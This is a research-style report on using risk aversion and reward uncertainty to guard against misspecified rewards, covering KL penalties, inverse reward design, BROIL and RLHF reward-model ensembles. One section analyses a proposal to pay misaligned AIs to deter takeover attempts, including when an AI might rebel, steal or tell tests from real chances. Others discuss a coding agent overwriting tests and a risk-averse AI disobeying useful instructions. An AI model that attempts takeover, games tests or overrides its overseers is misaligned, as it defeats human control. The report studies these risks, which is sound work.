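Such penalties protect against changes in the reward. In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) imagine an adversary who replaces the given reward function with one that makes the best achievable return as low as possible. Departing from the given reward counts against the adversary, and the form of the penalty determines how much. They prove that the best policy under the penalty is also optimal for the adversary's worst-case reward.

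Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, prove a version in which the adversary can move the vector of rewards for all actions in a state by a distance of at most b. Planning for the worst such change is equivalent to subtracting b times the length of the vector of action probabilities. Computing this penalty is much faster than computing the worst case explicitly. On a 5 × 5 gridworld, in a version that also allowed changes to the transitions, evaluating one policy took 0.02 seconds with penalties and 54.8 seconds without them.

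The penalties in these theorems do not depend on the spread of returns, so the theorems do not show that risk aversion protects against a wrong reward. For example, an entropy bonus treats two routes with a mean return of 11 alike, even if one of them is a gamble. An agent with such a penalty hedges against errors in the reward rather than against outcome risk, and how useful this is depends on which errors the penalty covers.

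#### What a KL penalty does on the lava map

Suppose the agent makes a single choice between the lava route, with a proxy return of 11, and the dirt route, with 7. If the KL penalty has weight τ, the best policy chooses each route with probability proportional to π₀(route) × exp(return/τ). If the reference policy π₀ takes each route half the time, the best policy takes the lava route with probability 1/(1 + exp(−4/τ)).

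| KL weight τ | Lava share, even reference | Mean true return | Lava share, reference with 1% lava | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% | −39 | 100% | −39 |
| 1 | 98.2% | −38.2 | 35.5% | −9.4 |
| 10 | 59.9% | −20.5 | 1.5% | 6.3 |
| 100 | 51.0% | −16.5 | 1.0% | 6.5 |

A heavier penalty moves the agent closer to its reference policy but never past it. No penalty weight brings the lava share below one half with the even reference. A moderate weight prevents most of the harm if the reference rarely enters lava, because whoever chose that reference already knew a good way to behave. The same holds for the KL penalties that developers use to train language models.

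Even a very good reference policy leaves some risk. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) points out that a policy with a KL penalty gives an action zero probability only if the reference policy does. To keep the agent out of the lava altogether, the designer needs a reference policy that never enters it.

#### Which errors the penalty covers

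Brekelmans and colleagues also work out exactly which changes in the reward a KL penalty covers. Let Δ(a) be the amount the adversary subtracts from the reward for action a. The adversary can make any changes that satisfy

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\exp\big(\Delta(a)/\tau\big)\le 1.$$

With the even reference and two routes, this becomes

$$\tfrac12\exp\big(\Delta_{\text{lava}}/\tau\big)+\tfrac12\exp\big(\Delta_{\text{dirt}}/\tau\big)\le 1.$$

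If the reward for dirt stays the same, the second term is already ½, so the adversary cannot lower the reward for lava at all, whatever the KL weight. The proxy gives dirt the correct reward but leaves out a penalty of 50 for lava, so no KL weight covers that change as it stands.

To lower the reward for one route, the adversary has to raise it for the other. In the worst case at τ = 1, it subtracts 0.675 from the lava route's reward and adds 3.325 to the dirt route's, which makes both worth 10.325. The agent then cannot gain by changing its mixture of routes.

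Adding a constant to the true returns of both routes can make them fit the condition without changing the difference between them, which is all that matters to the designer. At τ = 1, adding about 49.3 is enough. Brekelmans and colleagues guarantee that the agent's mean return under any permitted reward is at least the value of its penalized objective, which is 10.325 here. After subtracting the 49.3 again, the designer is guaranteed a mean true return of at least about −39, which she would also get from an agent that always drove through the lava.

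Enlarging the set of possible reward changes doesn't solve the problem. In the version by Derman and colleagues, a distance of b = 50 is enough to cover the missing lava penalty, but the best policy still takes the lava route with probability 0.53 because the same set contains a reward function that subtracts 50 from the dirt route. An agent that guards against every change of a given size guards against a penalty on dirt as much as one on lava, so it divides its choices almost evenly. In inverse reward design, by contrast, the agent is uncertain about the reward for terrain that was missing from training.

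This hedging can look odd. In a gridworld from the same work by Brekelmans and colleagues, the agent gets 5 for reaching a goal and −1 for stepping into water. In the cell next to the goal, the imagined adversary lowers the reward for moving to the goal and raises the reward for moving towards the water. An agent with a strong entropy bonus hedges against this by sometimes moving towards the water.

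There is some evidence that entropy can help in practice when the training reward is wrong. Husain and colleagues trained Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm with an entropy bonus, to balance a pendulum upright. They made the training reward penalize bad positions less by adding about 5 wherever it was −5 or lower, then tested the agent on the original reward. Agents with a moderate entropy bonus did better than agents without one, but too large a bonus hurt performance. A simulated running robot showed the same pattern. However, the altered pendulum reward was still highest for the upright position, whereas the proxy on the lava map ranks the harmful route first.

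### Harm that requires a gamble

The case for outcome risk aversion is strongest when an agent can do harm only by taking a large gamble. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers an AI with a goal its developers did not intend, such as making paperclips. The AI could try to take control of the world's resources, but it would lose everything if the attempt failed. A risk-neutral AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount and had a 50% chance of taking over the universe would refuse any guaranteed payment smaller than half the universe.

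Forethought suggests training AIs to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power, and paying them to cooperate. As an ideal, it recommends a utility function over wealth w of the form

$$u(w)=1-e^{-aw},$$

where a larger coefficient a means more risk aversion. Its main example uses a = 0.01, with wealth in dollars. Utility can never exceed 1, and $500 already has a utility of 0.993, so the rest of the universe adds almost nothing.

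Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of bringing unlimited wealth and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing. Its expected utility is 0.5. Suppose the AI also believes there is only a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. It prefers to cooperate if

$$0.51\,\big(1-e^{-0.01x}\big)>0.5,$$

which holds when x is more than 100 × ln 51, or just over $393. An offer of $394 is therefore enough. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, that is worth the same as a wage of about 10 cents a day. If the AI trusted the promise at 90%, $82 would do.

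The AI's existing wealth does not affect these choices, so it does not take more risk as it gets richer. Adding wealth $w$ to every outcome multiplies each term $e^{-ax}$ by the same factor $e^{-aw}$, which leaves the ranking of the options unchanged.

CVaR would not do this job well, because a CVaR agent chooses the $394 only when α is between 0.49 and 0.5. At any α up to 0.49, both options score 0, since each has at least a 49% chance of leaving the AI with nothing. Above 0.5, CVaR counts some of the successful rebellions, and unlimited wealth outweighs any payment. The utility function works because it limits how much a huge prize can count.

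This case is an exception to the claim that risk aversion over outcomes never protects against a misspecified reward. The AI has the wrong goal and no doubts about it, yet its dislike of risky outcomes prevents a catastrophe. As on the lava route with the loose edge, the AI avoids the harmful behavior because it is a gamble even under the wrong reward. In both cases, the protection fails if the behavior stops being risky under that reward.

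#### Why more risk aversion is not always better

Forethought itself warns against making an AI too risk-averse, because it might then prefer stealing a small amount to working for its wages. In its example, the AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. The table adds the rebellion and shows the expected utility of each option.

| Coefficient a | Rebellion | Payment | Theft | Choice |
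|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.500 | 0.439 | 0.048 | Rebellion |
| 0.01 | 0.5000 | 0.5001 | 0.094 | Payment |
| 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.390 | Payment |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.626 | Theft |

The AI switches from payment to theft at a coefficient of about 0.072, where 0.99 × (1 − e^(−10a)) equals 0.51. With an offer of $394, the coefficient therefore has to lie between about 0.01 and 0.072. Offering ten times as much reduces the lower limit to about 0.001 but hardly changes the upper limit, because a very risk-averse AI gains almost nothing from a larger payment. If the AI trusted the offer more and thought payment was 90% likely, the upper limit would rise to about 0.24.

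Like the loopholes with steady returns, the $10 theft offers a small, nearly certain gain. If stealing were certain to succeed but meant forfeiting its payment, an AI with the recommended coefficient of 0.01 would steal any amount above about $69 rather than accept a 51% chance of $394. Risk aversion deters the AI from rebelling but gives it no reason to avoid a dishonest gain that is certain.

Forethought argues that accidentally rewarding an AI for cheating on its tasks need not undo its risk aversion, because cheating and risk aversion are compatible in principle. This helps if the aim is to prevent rebellion, but it also means that a risk-averse AI can keep cheating wherever cheating reliably earns reward.

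#### Objections to the proposal

A very capable AI might be almost certain that a rebellion would succeed. Once success seems more likely than payment, no offer is large enough, since even unlimited pay has a utility of at most 1. Forethought accepts this and hopes instead for deals with earlier, weaker AIs, which could not rule out that an apparent opportunity to rebel was a test. Developers could pay these AIs to reveal their real goals or to help make later systems safe. Unless those earlier deals have already worked, the protection is weakest for the systems that could do the most damage.

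Cooperation might also be riskier for an AI than it looks. An AI that wants paperclips cares how many the whole world makes in the long run, and that number is very uncertain if people stay in charge. A successful takeover would reduce this uncertainty, which a risk-averse AI would count in favor of attempting one. Forethought calculates that the effect is extremely small and that slightly higher pay for cooperating would outweigh it.

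In practice, a risk-averse AI may also refuse useful work. If it cares about human welfare, it might disobey an instruction that would almost certainly do a lot of good but slightly increase the risk of a disaster. Paying the AI can help, because it can use its wages to limit the damage if a disaster happens. If it expects to manage this in half of disasters, it will accept instructions that double the risk. If it expects to manage this in 90% of them, it will accept a tenfold increase. For an instruction that multiplied a tiny risk by a thousand, the figure would have to be 99.9%. Forethought therefore advises developers not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximizing welfare without constraints.

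Other people or AIs could try to outbid the developers, but according to the proposal, a risk-averse AI cares more about whether an offer is credible than about its size. If it thinks its developers are 51% likely to keep their promise and an outsider is at most 50% likely to, it will take the developers' $394 over the outsider's offer of the entire universe. But an outsider whom the AI trusted more than its developers could win it over just as cheaply.

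The largest uncertainty is whether training would produce this kind of risk aversion. One reason to think it might is that developers can grade choices between gambles exactly, by calculating which option has the higher expected utility. They have no such formula for whether an AI has followed a complicated instruction. Forethought also mentions an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), in which fine-tuning the language model GPT-4o on only 32 examples led it to make risk-averse choices between gambles and describe itself as risk-averse.

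Developers can train an AI on small gambles, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. The proposal suggests training with prizes below $1,000 and testing with prizes of up to $100,000. In initial language-model experiments that the proposal describes as its own team's work, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used several training methods and found that risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. This is encouraging, but a model's choice in a test is weak evidence of what it would do with a real opportunity, especially if it can tell the two apart.

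## When uncertainty about the reward gives no protection

When the ledge was closed, an agent averse to reward uncertainty took the dirt route, worth 7, instead of the lava route, worth 11, because one of its candidate reward functions included a penalty of 50 for lava. This caution works only if the agent considers a large enough penalty possible and gives it enough probability. Even then, it may keep the agent away from things the designer would have liked.

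### The true reward is missing

Suppose the agent considers only two lava penalties, 0 and 1. The lava route then returns either 11 or 10, both better than 7. The agent crosses the lava at every α, and its true return is −39.

More evidence does not help. If the designer steered the robot around the lava a hundred times, the agent would conclude that the penalty is 1, because a penalty of 1 explains her behavior better than no penalty does. It would then be nearly certain of a false reward function and would still cross the lava, because only a candidate penalty above 4 could make it take the dirt.

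A wider range of penalties would fix this example, but the agent also needs features that can express what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use reward functions that are linear in the features, and they do not expect inverse reward design to work well unless the prior assigns some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Their example is a version of Lavaland that describes each terrain by the amounts of red, green and blue in its color. Probably no linear function of those three numbers would come close to the true reward.

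Suppose lava is pure red, grass is pure green, and dirt is the brownish color halfway between them. Any reward function that is linear in color must then give dirt the average of the rewards for lava and grass. If the designer values dirt at 0 and grass at −1, every linear function that agrees with her on dirt and grass gives lava a reward of 1. Even if the agent considered thousands of these functions and planned for the worst of them, lava would still look like the best of the three terrains. The more strongly the agent believes that she dislikes grass, the more attractive lava becomes. A group of learned reward models that share an error fails in the same way.

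An agent in this position may not appear uncertain. In one experiment in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, the true reward depended on products of features as well as on the features themselves. An agent that wrongly assumed a linear reward became nearly sure which reward function was the true one, but it did badly in new environments. An agent that allowed for the products did much better, even though it still asked the designer only about linear functions.

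### The agent becomes confident and wrong

Now suppose the agent does consider a penalty of 50 and gives it a prior probability of 0.05. At α = 0.1, it takes the dirt as long as this probability is above 0.008. The designer's proxy cannot change the probability if her training map has no lava, unless the agent thinks she had a chance to notice the harm.

Suppose she tested the robot in a simulator that included the lava corridor but not the damage lava does. She watched the robot reach the target in nine moves and saw nothing wrong. The agent knows where she tested it and assumes she judged each route by its true return. To keep the calculation short, assume she could choose between only two proxies, one that sends the robot through the lava and one that sends it along the dirt.

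If lava reduces the true return by 50, the two routes have true returns of −39 and 7, a difference of 46. Inverse reward design then models the designer as choosing the lava proxy with probability 1/(1 + e^(46β)), where β is the competence the agent attributes to her. If lava is harmless, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−4β)). Bayes' rule gives the following results.

| β | Chance of choosing the lava proxy if lava costs 50 | Posterior probability of the penalty | CVaR of the lava route at α = 0.1 | Choice |
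|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.05 | −14 | Dirt |
| 0.01 | 39% | 0.038 | −8.2 | Dirt |
| 0.05 | 9.1% | 0.0086 | 6.7 | Dirt |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 0.0009 | 10.6 | Lava |
| 1 | about 10⁻²⁰ | below 10⁻²¹ | 11 | Lava |

The agent switches to the lava at a β of about 0.052, where its model gives a designer who minded the lava about an 8% chance of still choosing this proxy. In fact, the designer was certain to miss the damage, because the simulator never showed it. At β = 1, no sample of reward functions the agent could realistically draw would contain the lava penalty, so the agent behaves as if it had only the proxy, and aversion to reward uncertainty makes no difference.

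A low β gives only temporary protection. Suppose β is 0.01 and the designer chooses a proxy for each of several similar maps in the same simulator. After seven maps, the probability of the penalty is about 0.0076, and the agent crosses. The designer made the same mistake seven times, and the agent counted it as seven independent pieces of evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that their model implicitly treats errors as independent, and they hoped to develop models that allow for systematic errors.

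*Active Inverse Reward Design* warns that too low a β wastes information and too high a β can lead to overfitting. But its simulated designer answered with the same β the agent assumed, so the experiments don't show what happens when the agent assumes the wrong one. More generally, according to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), a stricter model of human feedback leaves fewer candidate rewards, which reduces the error the agent can measure. If the stricter model is less realistic, it also adds an error of unknown size.

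One remedy is for the agent to consider that the designer may have been unable to see the harm. If it assigns a 20% probability to the simulator hiding any damage, the probability of the penalty never falls below about 0.0104, regardless of β and how many maps she tests in the simulator. The agent therefore stays on the dirt. This works only if the agent's builder thinks of that possibility, but the builder need not know that the hidden danger is lava.

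*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies a similar idea to robots that learn from demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. If the robot treated the whole demonstration as deliberate, it would misjudge how much distance from people matters. The paper's robot looks for features the teacher seems to have neglected, discards what the demonstrations implied about them, and becomes uncertain about them again.

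Their method also uses a language model to classify features as relevant or irrelevant to the task, and the robot then assumes that the weights of the irrelevant features are close to zero. If the language model misclassified a hazard as irrelevant, the robot could again become confident that it was harmless. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that errors in this classification carry over into the robot's prior.

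### The agent avoids good things too

An agent that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. Suppose the short corridor contains moss instead of lava, and the agent believes with probability 0.9 that the designer values moss at 30 and with probability 0.1 that she values it at −5. The moss route then returns 41 or 6, with a mean of 37.5. Its CVaR at 0.1 is 6, so the agent takes the dirt route, which returns 7. It gives up 30.5 points on average to avoid a 0.1 chance of scoring 1 point less.

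The BROIL objective, which combines the mean and the CVaR over reward functions, can avoid this mistake. The agent takes the moss route when λ, the weight on the mean, is above about 0.03. At λ = 0.05 it is still almost as wary of lava as before, because the probability of the lava penalty at which it takes the detour rises only from 0.008 to 0.0084. But if the possible penalty for moss were 50 instead of 5, λ would have to be above 0.64, and the agent would then ignore a lava penalty of 50 even if the probability of that penalty were as high as 0.019. No setting of λ separates good surprises from bad ones in general.

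#### BROIL's experiments

Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on a factory machine that ages in four stages. At each stage, the agent can replace parts or do nothing. Replacing parts has a fairly predictable cost, while doing nothing is usually cheap but might be very expensive, especially late in the machine's life. The agent had no demonstrations to learn from, so it planned with 2,000 reward functions sampled from its prior and applied CVaR at α = 0.01.

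With all the weight on the mean, the policy never replaced parts. As the weight moved to CVaR, it began to replace them some of the time. With all the weight on CVaR, it sometimes replaced them in the second and third stages and always did in the fourth. A small loss in mean return gave a large improvement in CVaR.

Randomizing helps this agent, although it never helped an agent averse to outcome risk on the lava map. Suppose two routes are each worth 11 before penalties. One candidate reward subtracts 10 for mud on the first route, and another subtracts 10 for ice on the second, so each route is worth 1 in the worst case. If the agent tosses a coin to choose a route, its mean return is 6 under both candidates. BROIL averages over the coin toss before it compares the candidates, so it ranks the coin toss above either route.

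In a second experiment, the agent saw one demonstration in a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator kept to white cells on the way to the exit, so the penalty for red remained unclear. The agent sampled 2,000 reward functions that might explain the demonstration and used α = 0.05 for CVaR. When it optimized only the mean, it took a shortcut through red. When it compared itself with the demonstrator and optimized only CVaR, it avoided red entirely. It took more shortcuts as the weight on the mean increased.

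Even a maximally cautious agent, however, does not always avoid what is unfamiliar. Without the demonstrator as a reference point, the agent that optimized only CVaR took a shortcut through one red cell. White cells might also carry a penalty, so a long route through them could be worse than a short one that included some red.

Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with two older methods. LPAL plans for the worst possible reward function, even if that function contradicts the demonstration. LPAL avoided red but behaved so randomly that it did not always reach the exit quickly. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which ignores risk, sometimes cut through red and sometimes moved away from the exit. BROIL did better than both methods on mean return and CVaR.

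BROIL optimizes those two measures, and the researchers calculated them over reward functions from the agent's own posterior. The comparison therefore shows that BROIL hedges well if the posterior is sound, but it does not test the agent against a true reward missing from its samples. Some of the older methods' trouble also came from trying to copy how often the demonstrator visited each kind of cell, rather than from how they handled risk.

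#### Tests on simulated robots

Javed and colleagues later tested PG-BROIL, their extension of BROIL, on simulated robots. In one task, crossing a gray area was slightly good on average but had a 5% chance of being extremely bad. The robot drove straight through when most of the weight was on the mean, and took a longer path around almost the whole area when most of it was on CVaR. Putting all the weight on CVaR made learning unstable, so the resulting policy was worse in both mean and CVaR than one with λ = 0.2.

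Caution did not always reduce useful work. In the TrashBot task, a robot had to pick up trash in a white area and stay out of the gray area around it. It learned from three comparisons, each between two human-driven runs. The better runs also spent more time in the white area, so the robot could mistake being there for the goal. In another task, a robot arm called Reacher had to reach a target, and its training gave no information about one region of the table that sometimes lay in the way.

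| Method | Trash collected | Steps in gray area | Reacher: steps in unknown region | Reacher: steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (GAIL) | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| Imitation, averse to outcome risk (RAIL) | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Single most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Mean of the posterior | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

PG-BROIL collected the most trash because its candidate rewards gave the white area different values. A robot that stayed there would have done badly under many of them, but picking up trash was a safer way to earn reward.

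Of the methods here, RAIL comes closest to being averse only to outcome risk. It spent less time in the gray area than GAIL, which does the same kind of imitation without the risk aversion, but it also collected less trash. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs. This is weak evidence about outcome risk aversion, since neither method had a designer's faulty reward to optimize. RAIL and GAIL also learned only from the better run in each pair, while the other three methods used the comparisons. The table's TrashBot results for PG-BROIL use its best value of λ.

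### Asking the designer

An agent that only avoids what it is unsure about never learns whether it needed to. Suppose it gives the lava penalty a probability of 0.05 and can ask the designer, who always answers correctly, whether lava is harmful. It then crosses the lava if it is harmless and takes the dirt if not. Its average return is 0.95 × 11 + 0.05 × 7 = 10.8, compared with 7 if it always takes the dirt. With the moss, asking raises its average return from 7 to 37.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be key to dealing with wrong rewards.

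Good questions often concern behavior the designer would never choose. In an example from *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Alice wants a program to buy her flights. In training, her proxy reward leads it to buy a cheap nonstop flight that happens to be in the daytime, so she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalize overnight flights. The program then asks her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. The first would lead it to buy an overnight flight for $6, and the second a daytime flight for $8. She wants neither flight, but choosing the second reward function reveals that she dislikes flying overnight.

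#### How the agent chooses its questions

The agent that Liampas tested on batches of environments asks the designer questions, each made up of five candidate reward functions. For each environment in the batch, the designer picks the candidate that leads to the best behavior there. The agent adds the candidates to a question one at a time, adjusting each so that the answers should reduce its uncertainty as much as possible across the whole batch. It updates its posterior after every answer and carries that posterior over to the next batch.

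The main measure was regret, the true reward an agent loses by planning with its posterior instead of the true reward function. With batches of ten environments, regret fell to zero after 10 answers, all to the same question, compared with 30 answers for batches of five. When the agent asked about a single environment, its regret was close to zero after about 50 questions but never reached it, because one environment does not reveal every difference between reward functions.

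Answering the questions still takes the designer a lot of work. Liampas tried asking for one answer per batch instead of one per environment, but the agent never settled on a reward function. Because the agent asks about environments it has already met, it has to rely on caution the first time it encounters something new.

#### Later work on questions

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) estimates how many answers a simulated robot needs to predict a person's preferences with 10% error. With a flexible reward model, the robot needed 958 answers when questions were random, 563 when they were chosen for the information they would provide, and 413 with the best method tested. A linear model never reached 10% error, even with the best questions, because it could not represent the true reward.

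Merker and colleagues focus the robot's questions on the features that the teacher seems to have neglected. In simulations of a robot arm, this recovered 13.0% more of the true reward than standard questions on average after five questions, and 30.8% more in the best case. In a study with 12 people, telling them which feature the robot was unsure about also helped. However, the study gave the robot a correct list of neglected features. In the simulations, where the robot had to infer the list, it sometimes discarded good information about a feature the teacher had handled well, and needed more answers to recover it.

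Telling people what to focus on can also hurt performance when overdone. In simulations with one neglected feature, the robot's performance improved over the first few questions and then declined. The simulated teacher compared the options only by that feature, so its answers gave no information about how to weigh it against the others.

#### When asking fails

An agent that asks the designer replaces some of its caution with trust in her answers. Suppose the agent again gives the lava penalty a probability of 0.05, and the designer says that lava is harmless. If the agent thinks she is wrong less than about 13% of the time, one such answer lowers the probability below 0.008, and the agent crosses. If it thinks she is wrong 30% of the time, it crosses after she says so three times.

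If her errors are independent, she will wrongly call a harmful lava corridor harmless three times in a row only 2.7% of the time. But if she has misunderstood what lava does to the robot, she will give the same wrong answer every time, and the robot will cross lava it would have avoided if it had never asked.

People also have to see a harm to object to it. Merker and colleagues showed their participants simulated movements because letting a real robot perform arbitrary ones would be unsafe. A designer who answers questions by watching the simulator that does not show lava damage will approve the lava route again. The simulated designers in the experiments of Liampas and *Active Inverse Reward Design* knew the true reward, so they could not miss a harm in this way.

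An agent may also never ask about the penalty that matters. Suppose it chooses the question from which it expects to learn the most. If it gives the lava penalty a probability of 0.05, it expects a truthful answer about lava to provide about 0.29 bits. After the designer's misleading test at β = 0.1, it expects only about 0.01 bits, so it will probably ask about something else. This measure also ignores the size of the penalty, since a truthful answer about a penalty of 50 provides no more bits than one about an equally likely penalty of 1. If the agent doesn't ask, the designer has to raise the subject herself, and an agent that considered only penalties of 0 and 1 would take even her strongest warning to mean a penalty of 1.

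## Reward models for language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a network separate from the language model, called the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The language model then writes answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model is the proxy reward. Because it has learned from a limited number of comparisons, it overrates some answers, and training pushes the language model towards them.

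Most reward models assume that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ on a prompt x with probability

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)\big)},$$

where r is the score. A lead of 1 point means that about 73% of people would prefer the higher-scoring answer. Training usually also includes a KL penalty, which keeps the language model close to the one it started from and, as with the lava map, hedges against some errors in the reward.

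### Where chance comes in

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an MDP in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The next state is always the same text with that token added, as in a gridworld where every move succeeds. A single reward model always gives the same score to the same answer, so if it wrongly gives an answer 2 points, the CVaR of that answer is 2 at every α.

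Two sources of spread remain, since prompts differ and the language model picks its tokens at random.

A language model has no control over its prompts, and differences in reward between them give it little reason to change its answers. Suppose it could give the highest-scoring answer to every prompt. No other policy would score better on any prompt, and CVaR is monotone, so this policy would have the best CVaR at every α. Without a KL penalty, a perfectly flexible model would therefore give the same answers at any level of risk aversion, including any that the reward model overrates. Real models are less flexible, so it matters which prompts their training concentrates on.

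Random sampling matters more. Suppose a user asks a hard question and the model can't predict which of its attempts will turn out well. A definite answer scores 3 in 70% of samples and −1 in the rest, for a mean of 1.8, while a vague, nicely formatted answer always scores 1.5. For α of at least 0.3, the CVaR of the definite answer is 3 − 1.2/α, which is below 1.5 when α is below 0.8. A risk-averse model with such an α therefore gives the vague answer. That may be reasonable if vague answers deserve 1.5, but if the reward model overrates them, risk aversion has led the model to exploit a flaw that reliably raises its score, as it did with the racing boat.

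Tool use reintroduces randomness from the environment. When a model searches the web or runs a program, the same tokens can lead to different results because the tool's output can vary. A coding agent might fix a bug honestly and still fail an unreliable test, while overwriting the test would guarantee a pass. An agent averse to outcome risk would then have an extra reason to cheat, unless random inspections made cheating the riskier choice.

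### Training on the worst answers

Chaudhary and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to be averse to outcome risk. At each step, the model completed a batch of prompts and a fixed reward model scored the completions. Training used the whole batch at first, then gradually dropped more of the highest-scoring completions until it used only the lowest-scoring share α. Because each batch contained many prompts, this share reflected both hard prompts and unlucky samples.

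One task was to finish movie reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative prompts, completions scored −0.44 on average after risk-averse training and −1.16 after ordinary RLHF. On two tasks that required avoiding toxic text, risk-averse training raised scores from 1.69 to 2.06 and from 2.56 to 2.83. The risk-averse model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews.

In one example, a review called a movie awful and its plot stupid, then broke off after the words "The acting". The ordinary model's continuation scored −1.50. The risk-averse model wrote that the acting was fantastic and praised the story and characters, scoring 0.69. This was a success because the task rewarded positive sentiment, but it would have been a failure if the designer had wanted a believable review. The score doesn't measure whether the continuation fits the opening.

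In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate CVaR separately for each prompt, so it covers only the variation among sampled answers. They also train a single model that takes α as an input, so a user can choose how cautious it is. In a safety task with a 70-million-parameter model, the worst fifth of answers scored 5.57 after training with α = 0.9 and 8.48 after training with α = 0.1. The adjustable model scored 8.54 at α = 0.2, a level it had not trained on.

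These experiments show that CVaR training can make rare bad answers less bad if the reward model gives them low scores, but they don't show what happens to answers that the reward model overrates. Such answers tend to fall outside the worst-scoring share, so training gives the language model no incentive to avoid them. Liu, Wu and colleagues also had a separate language model judge the answers, and its verdicts broadly matched the scores. They still warn that optimizing a learned proxy may lead to reward hacking, and recommend human evaluation.

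### Three kinds of spread

Developers can collect several scores for a prompt in three ways, and the spread of the scores means something different each time.

| What varies | What the spread shows | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The sampled answer, with one reward model | How consistently the language model scores well | Less random sampling |
| The person rating one answer | How much people disagree about it | Choosing whose opinion counts |
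| The reward model scoring one answer | How unsure the developers should be about its score | More comparisons of similar answers |

Only the third is uncertainty about the reward in this report's sense. The second, disagreement between raters, is harder to classify. The disagreement is real and more data won't remove it, but it also leaves open which reward function the language model should optimize.

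Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, aims to measure the second kind. The paper's quantile reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, from the 5% to the 95% quantile. It does this for 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, then combines the predictions with weights that depend on the prompt. Dorka calls the uncertainty it measures aleatoric.

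The spread only approximates human disagreement. The model combines the attributes by taking a weighted sum of their quantiles, which is exact only if a rater who is harsh on one attribute is equally harsh on the others. Dorka leaves training on conflicting ratings of the same answer to future work, so the spread reflects how ratings vary between answers that the network represents similarly. Some of that variation may come from differences the network does not detect.

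Dorka used these quantiles to train a language model with eight billion parameters. A risk-averse version maximized the average of −exp(−λr) over the predicted scores r, which gives low scores extra weight. The lowest quantiles of its answers' scores were higher than those of a risk-neutral version, and the mean was about the same. However, these scores all came from the quantile reward model, so they don't show that people would have disliked fewer answers.

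Penalizing disagreement among raters can protect against a wrong reward if some raters notice a problem that the others miss. For example, most raters might like a confident medical answer that the two doctors among them hate. If the data kept the doctors' ratings separate, the low quantiles would reflect their opinion. If the answer fooled the doctors too, the raters would agree and the predicted spread would probably be small.

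### Ten reward models and a suspect answer

Developers usually measure the third kind of spread by training an ensemble of several reward models that differ in their random starting point or their data. Suppose an ensemble has ten models. Eight of them score a suspect answer at 2 and the other two score it at −3, while all ten score a safe answer at 0.8.

The mean score for the suspect answer is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−3) = 1.0. The two possible scores are 5 apart, so the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 5² = 4.

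| Rule | Suspect answer | Safe answer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the eight lenient models, CVaR at any α | 2 | 0.8 | Suspect |
| Mean of all ten | 1.0 | 0.8 | Suspect |
| CVaR at 0.5 over the ten models | 0 | 0.8 | Safe |
| Minimum | −3 | 0.8 | Safe |
| Mean minus half the variance | −1.0 | 0.8 | Safe |
| Entropic formula with parameter 1 | −1.42 | 0.8 | Safe |

Of the rules that use all ten models, only the mean selects the suspect answer. As in inverse reward design, averaging the candidates removes the caution. In the first row, the agent has only one score for each answer, so CVaR changes nothing.

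Taking the minimum works only if the models' scores are comparable. Human comparisons provide information only about differences between answers to the same prompt, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for that prompt and fit the data equally well. Suppose the two critical models add 6. They now give the suspect answer 3 and the safe answer 6.8, with the same margin between them as before. But the lowest score for the suspect answer is now 2, from the lenient models, while the lowest for the safe answer is still 0.8, so the minimum selects the suspect answer. The same problem of where to put the zero came up on the lava map. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) address it by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each compared pair towards zero.

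### One formula behind the rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can change the probabilities of the possible scores. Let p be the original distribution of the score R for one answer, and Q the adversary's replacement. The adversary wants a low mean score but pays θ times the KL divergence between Q and p. The answer is then worth

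$$\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[R]+\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}=-\theta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[\exp(-R/\theta)\big].$$

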